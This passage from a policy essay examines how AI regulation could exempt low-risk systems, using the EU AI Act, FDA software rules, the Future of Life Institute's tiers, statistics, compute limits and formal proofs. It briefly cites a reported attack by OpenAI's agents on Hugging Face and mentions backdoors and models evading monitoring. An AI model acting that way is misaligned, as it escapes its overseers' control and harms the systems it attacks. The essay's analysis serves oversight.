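Even without tampering, a device's calculation can change while its layers keep their shape. In 2020 Deniz Mengu and colleagues showed that small shifts between layers can sharply reduce accuracy. They made their networks more robust by including random shifts in the training, though this made the networks somewhat less accurate when the layers were aligned. On a factory floor, vibration and heat could gradually move the layers, so an inspector would have to test the assembled device as well as measure its parts.

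A fixed design can also prevent misuse by the device's owner. In 2022 Bijie Bai and colleagues designed a camera whose layers form an image of one kind of object and scramble the rest. Their version showed handwritten 2s and turned other digits into noise. Because the layers scramble the light before it reaches the sensor, the camera never records a clear picture of the other objects that someone could later steal or demand. It is not clear how well the method would work on more complex scenes, such as faces in a street.

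But a fixed shape gives no protection if the intended use is itself harmful. A stack trained to recognize a type of vehicle could open a car park gate or guide a weapon, and its speed and low power consumption would be useful for both. In either case, the plastic might qualify for the polymer exemption, which covers only the chemistry.

Not all computing materials are fixed. In 2022 Ryan Lee, Erwin Mulder and Jonathan Hopkins built a lattice of 21 beams with adjustable stiffness, which learned to change shape in a chosen way when pushed and could later learn other responses. In 2024 Shuaifeng Li and Xiaoming Mao showed how to train lattices to classify data, with forces as the inputs and movements as the outputs. A lattice could count as frozen only if its beams stay as printed, or if its maker locks adjustable beams after training.

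## Low-risk classes in AI law and in published proposals

The European Union's AI Act places heavy duties on a minority of AI systems and lets most of the rest onto the market without them. It classifies systems mainly by their intended use, so a frozen network and one that keeps learning belong to the same class if they do the same job. American law on medical software works in a similar way, but some published proposals take a lack of agency into account.

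### Sorting by use in the European Union

Article 3 of the Act defines an AI system as one that operates with some autonomy, infers from its input how to produce outputs, and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" makes learning after deployment optional, so freezing a product does not take it outside the Act. A frozen bolt camera is an AI system under this definition, as is a chatbot that its maker retrains nightly.

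The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview for the public, describes four levels of risk, from banned practices down to minimal risk, and notes that most systems pose limited to no risk. The line that matters for an exemption is the one below "high-risk". A system can be high-risk in two ways:

- It is a safety component of a product such as a lift or a medical device, or is itself such a product, and EU product law requires an outside body to assess that product.
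- Its intended purpose appears on a list of uses in Annex III. The list covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records, provide for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment before release. For most uses in Annex III, the maker carries out that assessment itself. Low-risk status therefore mostly spares a company paperwork rather than a wait for an authority's decision.

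A use that is not listed in Annex III is not classed as high-risk, however dangerous it may be. The annex has no entry for chemistry, so a frozen molecule generator falls outside the high-risk class without needing an exemption, although other laws still forbid using it to make chemical weapons.

### Four ways out of the high-risk class

Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt a system with a listed use from the high-risk class if the system meets at least one of four conditions. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on May 19, is the most detailed official interpretation of these conditions. The examples in this table are the Commission's.

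| Condition | A system that could be exempt | A system that could not |
|---|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | It sorts school applications by the grade applied for | It labels documents in a visa file "useful" or "less useful" |
| It improves the result of finished human work | It flags contradictions in a finished document | It checks a person's plan and offers a substantially different one |
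| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review | It compares officials' completed eligibility checks with earlier ones | It looks for inconsistent hiring decisions and evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics |
| It prepares for an assessment | It shows an official the legal provisions that bear on a benefits claim | It recommends how to decide the claim |

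Meeting one condition is enough, even if some risk remains, because the law assumes that a system with such a small task does not materially influence the decision. The provider therefore does not have to show that its system is harmless. The European Commission wants authorities to read the conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

The visa example shows that limiting a program's possible outputs does little to qualify it for the exemption. An exempt program may scan the documents, file them in fixed folders such as "travel itinerary" and mark exact duplicates. It loses the exemption if it labels them "useful" or "less useful", even though there are fewer labels than folders, because the labels express a judgement about the evidence in somebody's case.

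A system that profiles people does not qualify for the exemption, whichever condition it meets. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate a person, for example by predicting their reliability or performance at work. The system in the table that evaluates recruiters fails for this reason. A customs system that assesses cargo by its route and container number does not profile anyone.

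None of the conditions concerns learning, so a document sorter that retrains itself every week could qualify. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, the Commission extended its consultation to July 23 and promised a final version by the end of 2026. None seems to have appeared by early December.

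### Self-assessment and the public register

The provider decides for itself whether its system passes the filter. Before release, it must write down the system's intended purpose, why that purpose is on the list, which condition applies and why, and why the system does not profile people. It must also register the system in a public EU database. Authorities can demand the written assessment at any time, overrule it, and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

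As with the American exemption for food ingredients, the company judges its own product, but a European authority at least learns that the product exists.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed ending the registration duty as part of a package to simplify digital law. Providers would still have written the assessment, but authorities often would not have known to ask for it. The EU's data protection authorities advised against the change in January 2026.

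The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, kept the register. In the preamble, the legislators called registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". They only shortened the form, deleting two of its nine items: the summary of the provider's grounds for treating the system as not high-risk, and the list of member states where the system is available.

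The entry still lists the provider, the system, its purpose and the condition the provider relies on. A researcher could count the hiring tools whose providers claim they do only preparatory work, but could not see the reasons for those claims. Consumer Reports made a similar complaint about the short notices that the FDA has proposed for food ingredients already on sale. A Portuguese inspector could no longer tell from the entry whether a system is in use in Portugal, but can still ask for the full assessment, so the public loses more than the authorities do.

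### Safety components

The same regulation was also meant to narrow the other route into the high-risk class, which covers safety components. A component counts as a safety component if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure would endanger health, safety or property. The legislators thought this definition was too vague and likely to cover too many systems, so they specified that a safety function must be intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. They also excluded systems used only for non-safety aspects of matters such as convenience, automation and quality control.

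Under the next paragraph of the amended Act, that exclusion does not cover any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. The Act also no longer treats AI as high-risk when the product containing it needs outside assessment only for reasons other than health and safety, such as radio interference. Overall, the changes narrow the high-risk class fairly modestly.

The European Commission's draft guidelines predate the amendment, but their examples still fit it. A smart thermostat that learns a household's routines is not a safety component if the worst result of a failure is a cold room or a higher bill. Software that improves the efficiency of a gas appliance is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide. The thermostat falls outside the category even though it learns in use, and freezing the gas software would not exclude it.

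The factory camera's classification depends on what harm its mistakes can cause. A camera that only labels bolts for a worker performs quality control and probably falls outside the definition. If its signal drives a gate that could crush a hand, its failure could endanger somebody, but it would still be high-risk only if the machine needed outside assessment, which most factory machines do not. The classification is less clear when the camera misses a defect in a bolt that later holds down an aircraft seat, because the danger then arises in a different product from the one that contains the camera.

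### Later dates, and an advantage for unchanged designs

The rules for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from August 2, 2028 to regulated products. One reason is that the technical standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development. The filter was postponed too, so there is no record yet of how honestly providers apply it to themselves.

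The amended Act does exempt systems for staying the same in one situation. High-risk systems that reach the market before the new dates don't have to follow the rules unless their design later changes significantly. According to the preamble, a company that has lawfully sold one unit before the date can keep selling others of the same type with no new obligations.

A company that sells the first copy of a frozen program for ranking job applicants in November 2027 could sell identical copies for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, while a competitor that launched in January 2028 would have to meet them all. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

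This rule gives companies a reason to freeze their models, but at the wrong point, because it protects whatever was on sale on a certain date, whether or not a reviewer had tested it. A company that discovered a bias in its program might hesitate to fix it, since a significant redesign would end the program's protection. It is also unclear whether a program designed to keep learning counts as redesigned when it learns.

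A new annex lists codes that bodies assessing AI systems use to state which technologies they are competent to assess. One code covers systems that "learn from their environment", and another covers emerging technologies, including agentic AI. The codes don't affect a system's risk class.

### Human approval, agents and combined systems

Lacking an action channel does little to lower a system's risk class in Europe. The European Commission reasons that human review of the output does not change a system's purpose, so a provider cannot make a system low-risk by adding human approval. A program that shows a recruiter a ranked list of applicants is in the same class as one that sends out the rejections itself. *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Freshfields, describes human oversight as a duty for systems already classed as high-risk, not a way to avoid that classification.

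Human involvement can still help a provider show that its system has only a small task. Freshfields cites the Commission's example of software that writes job descriptions from inputs a recruiter has chosen. The text hardly affects who gets the job. A system that recommends how to decide a particular case does not qualify as preparatory. This seems right, because people easily stop checking a tool they trust.

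The Commission also addresses Drexler's concern that safe components can form a risky system. Suppose a company splits a hiring tool into separate modules for extracting qualifications from CVs, removing duplicates and arranging the results. Each might pass the filter alone, but if their joint output materially influences who gets an interview, the Commission would treat them as a single high-risk system and exempt none of them. The same applies to agentic systems whose linked actions together serve a listed purpose. A module stays exempt only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed into the decision.

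This rule is good but hard to enforce when the modules come from different companies and only the customer combines them. Under Article 25, a customer who gives a low-risk system a new, high-risk purpose takes over the provider's duties. A small firm that connects two products with a short script may not realize it has become a provider.

Agency alone does not make a system high-risk either. Collecting overdue invoices is not a listed use, so the chip's language model would probably stay out of the high-risk class even with the scaffold that lets it act.

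A sealed device that can only display text might not count as low-risk. The European Commission would infer high-risk purposes from a maker's advertising if the maker presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding them only in the terms of service would not be enough. A device with permanently fixed weights, sold for "any question you have", could therefore count as high-risk because buyers could foreseeably use it to assess job applicants.

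### Software outside American device law

In the United States, Congress drew a low-risk line for medical software in December 2016 by removing several functions from the legal definition of a medical device. Software outside the definition needs no FDA clearance, and its maker does not have to list it. One of these functions is clinical decision support, or software that advises health professionals. It must meet four conditions:

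- It does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or treatment guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- The professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations, and so need not rely primarily on them.

The FDA relaxed its reading of these conditions in January 2026 guidance. Under its 2022 guidance, the agency generally treated software as a device if the software gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

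None of the conditions requires a locked algorithm. The retina program IDx-DR was locked but still counted as a device because it analyses images. A program that reads patient records and suggests drugs could fall outside the definition of a device even if its maker retrained it monthly.

American law gives credit for human review, which the Commission's draft would not. The two positions are closer than they look, because the American condition concerns the quality of the explanation as well as the presence of a doctor. Its weakness is that the doctor only has to be able to check, so the software still qualifies if a busy doctor accepts a good explanation without reading it.

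Congress also excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The FDA has a similar policy for low-risk physical products, such as fitness bands. In July 2025 it warned Whoop, which makes such bands, that a feature for estimating blood pressure was an unauthorized medical device, even though the company called it a wellness feature. The January 2026 guidance allows some noninvasive wearables to estimate blood pressure if the maker does not offer them for diagnosing or managing a disease and meets other conditions.

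The same sensor and frozen algorithm can thus be a medical device under one policy and a wellness product under the next. A maker can also change a product's classification by changing the claims it makes about the product. Relying on claims works when they determine how people use the product. It works less well for blood pressure, because a falsely normal reading could keep someone from seeing a doctor whatever the packaging says.

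### The Future of Life Institute's tiers

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, proposed a scheme in February 2025 that looks at what a system can do instead of what it is for. It rates each system on three traits:

- Autonomy is strong if the system can perform many-step tasks or take complex actions in the world without significant human oversight. Self-driving cars and trading bots have it, and image classifiers do not.
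- Generality is strong if the system has a wide range of uses, performs tasks for which nobody specifically trained it, and has a significant ability to learn new ones. GPT-4 has it, and self-driving cars do not.
- Intelligence is strong if the system matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general model must do so across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has it, and the voice assistant Siri does not.

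The number of strong traits determines a system's risk tier, except that very large amounts of computing power always put it in the top tier.

| Tier | Systems | Requirements for training | Requirements for deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT0 | Weak in all three traits | None | None |
| RT1 | Strong in one | None | Safety audits by national authorities wherever people can use the system, including attacks on it with and without access to its internals |
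| RT2 | Strong in two | Registration with the national authority | Those authorities approve the company's assessment, which must keep the risk of major harm below a set level |
| RT3 | Strong in all three | The national authority approves a safety and security plan in advance | Those authorities certify a formal proof that the system meets its specifications, including a kill switch that nobody can remove |
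| RT4 | More than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in training, or more than 10²⁰ a second in use | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the limit | Prohibited on the same terms |

The institute places AlphaFold in RT1 because it is better than any person at one narrow task but is neither autonomous nor general. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, is also in RT1 because it could attempt almost any task but did few of them well. OpenAI's later model o3 is in RT2 because it combined generality with expert reasoning.

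A system strong in just one trait still needs a safety audit in every country where people can use it. A lack of agency therefore lowers a system's tier by one but does not exempt it. Freezing the weights matters even less. The ability to learn new tasks counts towards generality, but GPT-3 could do this through in-context learning, so a frozen GPT-3 would remain in RT1.

The lowest tier is surprisingly hard to qualify for. A camera that inspects bolts has neither autonomy nor generality, but it needs an audit if it matches a skilled inspector, because it is then strong in intelligence as the institute defines it. It would avoid the audit only if it were less capable. MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and video games, is among the examples of both generality and intelligence. It therefore belongs in RT2 with o3 based on its number of traits, although it is hard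 to see how its skill at chess could cause major harm.

The table below applies the European rules and the institute's tiers to the four test cases. The placements follow from the definitions and are not official.

| Test case | EU AI Act | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Factory camera | Not high-risk, unless a failure could hurt somebody and the machine needs outside assessment | RT0, or RT1 if it matches a skilled inspector |
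| Small language model in a chip, with only a screen | Depends on how the maker describes its uses | RT1 |
| The same chip in the invoice scaffold | Probably not high-risk | RT2 if it completes many-step tasks unsupervised |
| Molecule generator | Not high-risk, since no listed use covers it | RT1 if it matches expert chemists |
| AI-designed polymer | Not an AI system | Not an AI system |

The institute's scheme suits the molecule generator and the scaffold better because its tiers depend on what a system can do, and the European rules suit the camera better. If somebody pointed the camera at people queuing at a border, its classification under European law would change, but its tier under the institute's scheme would stay the same.

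### Tools and guarantees

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the institute, uses the same three traits in the essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Aguirre wants governments to stop anyone from developing systems strong in all three, which the essay calls AGI, and to encourage Tool AI instead. The chapter *Engineering the future* treats systems strong in only one trait as the least problematic. Its examples are an auction-bidding bot, a small language model and AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. According to the chapter, systems strong in two would take major efforts to manage.

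Aguirre accepts that a tool can be dangerous. The essay compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger: the chainsaw can injure its user, but it is not "inherently unsafe" in the way the tiger is. Without acting by itself, an AI tool could give a malicious person the skills of a team of chemists, or help somebody impersonate and manipulate others. The audit for RT1 fits this view, since even tools that are not inherently unsafe, such as chainsaws, need safety standards.

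Protection against alteration has a larger role in Aguirre's proposal than it has in the tiers. If a company releases a powerful model for anyone to modify, users can probably remove its safeguards, so Aguirre wants strict limits on what companies may release publicly. The United States did nearly the opposite in 2026, when it left open-weight models out of the government's reviews.

Aguirre is more optimistic than Drexler about combining systems. He thinks developers could build a highly capable and general system from components that are each far from AGI, as long as people can monitor how the parts work together. The Commission's approach of assessing the combination as a whole would be a sensible way to check this, because testing each part alone would miss the monitoring between them.

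"Tool" also means something different here than it did for Karnofsky, whose tools only displayed their results. The Future of Life Institute defines Tool AI as AI that people can control with a degree of assurance that matches its tier. An autonomous system could qualify if its maker could guarantee limits on what it does. Keep The Future Human describes such a guarantee as the probability of something happening, with a reason to believe that figure. Engineers can already prove simple properties of short programs, and Aguirre hopes that AI will extend such proofs to much more complex ones. For a camera that inspects bolts, testing its frozen network on 3,000 defective bolts already provides both the probability and the reason to believe it.

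## What would justify treating a class as generally safe

An authority that exempts a class of AI systems from individual review relies on five premises:

1. A maker and an inspector can check before release whether a system belongs to the class.
2. The properties that matter last for as long as people use the system.
3. The harm it can do is bounded in all foreseeable uses.
4. People can find faults after release and remedy them.
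5. Reviewing each system individually would cost more than the harm it prevents.

The fifth premise would be enough by itself, but it can't be measured because nobody can observe the harm that reviews of a new class would have prevented. The other four make it possible to estimate that harm. Checkable, lasting properties keep harmful systems rare, while limits and remedies reduce the damage from any that are released.

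### Checking membership

Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, asks what conditions must hold before a regulator can approve products one at a time. Drug regulation meets them fairly well. The product is a molecule that everyone can identify, the regulator can observe the trials, and doctors know most of the injuries to look for. Thousands of patients take the same substance, so statisticians can pool data from them.

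The most capable AI models fit this pattern badly. It is unclear, for example, whether each small set of add-on weights turns a model into a new product. Inspectors will miss dangerous variants if the authority counts every variant as a new product, because they will have too many to examine properly, or if it counts too few, because nobody will examine the rest.

An exemption has the same difficulty, and scaffolds make it worse. When the small firm connected its chip to email, the system lost two of the five properties even though the chip hadn't changed, so an inspector can't tell whether a model belongs to the class by examining the model alone. The best response is to define the class as finished devices, including their ports, surrounding programs and stated uses. A sealed device resembles Carpenter's molecule much more than a frontier model does, because every copy is identical. But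 this definition excludes bare chips, downloadable files and models on a company's servers, which are most of what AI companies sell.

### Whether the properties last

A device can keep all five properties and still become less accurate as its surroundings change. Its protection can also weaken even if the hardware stays the same. In the earlier example, an attacker who spent $500,000 on preparation broke even at 625 units. If someone published the method and preparation cost only $5,000, the attacker would break even by the seventh unit.

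An exemption doesn't have to last as long as the device, so an expiry date deals with much of this. Declining accuracy also matters less when the limit on harm doesn't depend on it. A camera that labels bolts can only mislabel them, however inaccurate it becomes. This argument doesn't work for software that looks for tumours, because a missed tumour is the harm the regulator wants to prevent.

### Bounding the harm

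"All foreseeable uses" is a demanding standard. Carpenter doubts that anyone can yet list what might go wrong with frontier AI, let alone assign probabilities, and it is hard to see how anyone could bound harms they can't list. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they can't be known. Carpenter's worry goes further, to harms that nobody has imagined. Medicine took a century or more to reach the point where the side effects of most drugs are familiar types with measurable rates.

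For a system with very few outputs, an inspector can start from the outputs instead. The bolt camera can reject a good bolt or pass a bad one. The harm from passing a bad one depends on what the bolt will hold, so the authority can exempt cameras that check furniture bolts but not aircraft bolts, without having to predict everything AI might do. Even a backdoor could only make the camera pass or reject a bolt.

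The language model in the chip has too many possible outputs for such a list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible texts of 200 tokens. Any bound on the harm would have to come from evidence about what the model can do, which is much harder to obtain.

### Finding and remedying faults

A sealed device can't be repaired, and harm it causes may not be traceable to it. Reporting rules can miss even conspicuous events, and a gradual rise in missed bolts would be far less noticeable. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires developers to report serious safety incidents, but the state said that the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

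California has since recommended a power to order the immediate shutdown of AI models in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Such an order would do little about 5,000 cameras with no network connection, because somebody would have to find and unplug each one.

The maker can prepare for this before the sale. The device could stop working on a set date unless its owner loads a signed permit for another year. The permit would contain only a new date, with no weights or program code, so loading it would be much safer than installing a software update. To revoke the exemption, the authority would withhold the next permit. However, anyone who controlled the signing key could stop every factory line that relies on the device at once. That may be tolerable for a bolt camera, because workers can inspect bolts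 by hand for a few days, but it would be far too dangerous for a pacemaker.

### When a review is worth its cost

Let *q* be the chance that a review catches a harmful system, *p* the chance that a system is harmful, and *L* the loss that a harmful system causes if it reaches the market. If the review itself costs *C* and the delay costs *D*, reviewing each system pays when

*q* × *p* × *L* > *C* + *D*

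Suppose, for illustration, that *q* is 0.5, *p* is 1 in 10,000, and review and delay together cost $50,000. If a harmful system causes a loss of $10 million, the review prevents an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.0001 × $10,000,000 = $500, so exemption is much cheaper. If the loss is $10 billion, the review prevents an expected loss of $500,000, ten times its cost. The review breaks even when the loss is $1 billion.

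This break-even loss moves a long way when the other numbers change.

| Assumptions | Loss above which review pays |
|---|---|
| As above | $1 billion |
| The delay lasts 90 days and costs a further $10,000 a day | $19 billion |
| One system in 100 is harmful | $10 million |
| Review catches only 1% of harmful systems | $50 billion |

The last row matters because a large possible loss justifies review only if the review can find the fault. If the feared fault is a well-hidden backdoor and the reviewer can only send the system questions, the authority would do better to demand access to the weights or keep the product out of dangerous uses.

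The formula leaves out some benefits of review. Carpenter notes that companies run more experiments when they know the regulator has a higher standard than their own. Review may therefore lower *p* even if the reviewer never rejects anything. An exemption can raise *p*, since a company that expects to fail review has a reason to redesign its product until it just fits the exempt class. The formula also leaves out safe products that a reviewer wrongly rejects, and it adds delay and harm together even though the company and its customers bear the delay, while the harm may fall on strangers.

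The hardest objection to the cost argument concerns rare disasters. Suppose that 99 in 100 harmful systems cause a loss of $10 million each and the remaining one causes $10 billion. The average loss is about $110 million, so a review is worth about $5,500, which is still less than it costs. But the single disaster accounts for 91% of the expected loss. If ten in 100 harmful systems were disasters, the average would be just over $1 billion and a review would be worth its cost. With so few harmful systems to observe, no regulator could tell from its records which of these situations it was in. An exemption is therefore much safer where the device's construction rules out disaster than where the authority has estimated that disasters are uncommon.

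Authorities can also study one product thoroughly and require later members of the class to match it, as the FDA does with new types of device. This is a middle option between reviewing every product and reviewing none. If the study costs $2 million and 400 products follow, the cost is $5,000 per product, plus the cost of checking that each one matches.

### What a clean record can show

The probability *p* has to come from somewhere, and a record without failures is weaker evidence than it looks. If each trial fails with probability *r*, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

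(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *r* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It implies that the camera, having caught 3,000 defective bolts in a row, probably misses fewer than one in a thousand.

The same rule applies to whole systems. If an authority has thoroughly reviewed 300 independently designed members of a class and found none harmful, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 are harmful. To support a rate of 1 in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 clean reviews, far more than the number of independent designs in most classes. At 1 in 100, individual review is worth its cost if a harmful member would do more than about $10 million of damage, so a cautious authority with 300 clean reviews could exempt the class only if the damage would be less than that, unless it had some other reason to think harmful members were rarer.

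The trials have to be independent, and copies of a frozen model are not. Suppose each camera has a 1% chance of a serious fault. If 5,000 cameras had separately made networks, about 50 would probably be faulty, and almost certainly between 30 and 75. If all 5,000 share one network, and any serious fault would be in that network, there is a 99% chance that none is faulty and a 1% chance that all are. The expected number is 50 in both cases, but a fault in the shared network would mean recalling every camera at once instead of making routine repairs.

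A long record in the field is also less informative when the copies are alike. For a group of *n* devices with correlation *ρ* between any two, the equivalent number of independent devices is roughly

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

If the correlation between device failures is just 0.1, testing 5,000 devices provides about as much evidence as ten independent trials. For a fault in the shared network, the correlation is close to 1, so 5,000 cameras amount to one trial. They still count as thousands of trials for faults that vary between units, such as a loose lens.

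Using different networks in different plants would help less than one might hope. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately and ran each version on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, because the programmers found the same parts of the problem difficult. Networks trained on similar pictures may well fail on the same inputs too.

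This changes what *L* means for the camera. In the earlier example, a new steel coating led each plant to pass an extra 180 bad bolts a day. If all 5,000 plants bought that steel at once, they would pass an extra 900,000 bad bolts a day. At $1 each, the losses would reach $10 million in 11 days. A plant that checked 500 passed bolts a day would need about a week to notice the change, so for garden chairs the damage could plausibly stay just within the limit. Without the daily check, the damage would exceed it.

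### Training compute as a ceiling

For a system whose outputs nobody can list, such as a language model, the remaining hope of bounding the harm is to show that the system isn't capable enough to do anything terrible. The simplest stand-in for capability is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in training. A common estimate for a language model multiplies the number of weights by the number of tokens in the training text and then by six. Meta trained the model in the Taalas chip on about 15 trillion tokens, so it took roughly

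6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7 × 10²³ operations.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report their safety tests if a model's training took more than 10²⁶ operations (*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, 2025). The chip's model is well below both thresholds.

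Compute is an attractive criterion mainly because people can count it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that risk from advanced AI is too hard to assess directly, and that a limit on operations is objective and lets a government act early. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that developers can estimate compute before training a model. But it recommends against using compute alone, partly because different kinds of models need very different amounts. A limit suited to language models might let through a biological model that is dangerous with far less compute.

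A fixed compute limit allows more capable models each year because developers find more efficient methods. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 10²⁵ in two years at the slow rate, and about 3 × 10²² at the fast one. This range is too wide for a regulator to confidently schedule reductions in the limit.

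A developer can also add capability without much training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training, and that a small model can learn from a larger one's outputs. Letting a model work for longer on each question can improve its answers too. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing rules that set compute thresholds and finds that none imposes a duty based on the compute used while the model is in use.

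These weaknesses matter more for an exemption than for a rule that selects models for extra scrutiny. If a scrutiny rule misses a dangerous model, any ordinary rules still apply to it, but an exemption removes the review that might have caught it. Researchers disagree about how useful compute thresholds are even for scrutiny. A very low limit could still be one of several criteria for exemption. A small image network may need only about 10¹⁸ operations, a hundred-millionth of 10²⁶. Even if efficiency kept improving 60-fold every year, closing that gap would take four and a half years.

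### Measuring the model instead of its training

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November 2026 that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts on average. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of ¼, its loss on that token is −ln(¼) ≈ 1.39. Unlike a limit on compute, a limit on loss would account for more efficient training methods, which reach a lower loss with the same compute.

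Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, because it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for solving problems. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's essay, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first even though it is the weaker model.

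Kaplan adds that developers could make the loss look worse without weakening the model. He also says that a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to give models unintended aims. According to the article, Kaplan wants to measure the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research, alongside loss.

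One way to test a finished model for dangerous capabilities is to compare people who have access to it with people who don't. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates shows how much the model helps.

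Such tests can be good at detecting a large effect, but an exemption needs evidence that the effect is small. Suppose 4 of 40 novices succeed without the model and 6 of 40 succeed with it. The measured benefit is 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −9 to +19, so the model could be useless or could nearly triple a novice's chances. Adding participants would narrow the interval, at considerable expense, but the experiment would still cover only the tasks its designers thought to include.

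A test result can also become outdated while the weights stay frozen, because people may find better prompts next year or build a scaffold that gets more out of the same model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* objects to relying mainly on tests because they cannot account for every risk. METR also finds that capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). A small, old model is probably easier to assess than those at the frontier, which makes the chip's language model a better candidate for such a test than most.

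### Proofs instead of tests

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input. In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably safe systems* that powerful AI should run only on hardware and software that come with proofs that they meet human specifications. A short program can check a proof even if finding it took enormous intelligence. People could therefore use a proof from an AI they do not trust or understand, as long as they trust the checker.

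*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Max Tegmark, Yoshua Bengio and others, sets out the parts that such a guarantee needs. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate that the system meets the specification within the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

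A proof about a neural network can start with a range of inputs. Suppose one unit in the camera's network computes 2*a* − 3*b* from the brightness of two pixels. If each brightness can change by up to 0.01, the result can change by at most 2 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.05. The verifier passes these ranges through the network layer by layer. If the entire range of the final defect score is above the rejection threshold, no brightness change within the original limits can turn a "reject" into a "pass".

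The ranges tend to widen with each layer, until they are too loose to prove anything. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues developed a more exact method and used it to verify properties of 300-unit networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Later methods work on image networks with millions of weights, but mostly verify how they respond to very small changes to the picture. AI has also become very good at writing proofs that a computer can check, the part of the plan that Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to do.

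Better proof-writing doesn't solve the problem of specifying what to prove. A proof that the supplier's camera never passes a defective bolt would need a mathematical definition of every picture of a defective bolt, and nobody has one. A proof that no output of the molecule generator can poison anyone would need a precise model of the human body. The proof would hold only for that model, so a molecule could still poison someone through a mechanism the model left out.

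The properties of inert AI are much easier to specify than good judgement about bolts. A programmer can state exactly that the device clears its memory before each picture, and that it sends out one of two signals whatever the network computes. A proof of these properties only has to cover the short, ordinary program around the network. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that a larger program, the operating system core seL4, matched its specification. It had about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took around 20 person-years. Such proofs assume that the hardware works as described, so the device would still need its seals.

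A proof can establish that the camera has only two possible outputs and stores nothing between pictures, while tests can estimate how often it gives the wrong output.

### Three policies

The first five-premise argument assumes that somebody requires approval. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out such a system, modelled on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft. A developer would need permission before training a model above a large compute threshold. During training, the regulator and the developer would agree on the requirements and on experiments to show that the model meets each one. Once the model passed those experiments, it could go on sale, subject to continuing conditions.

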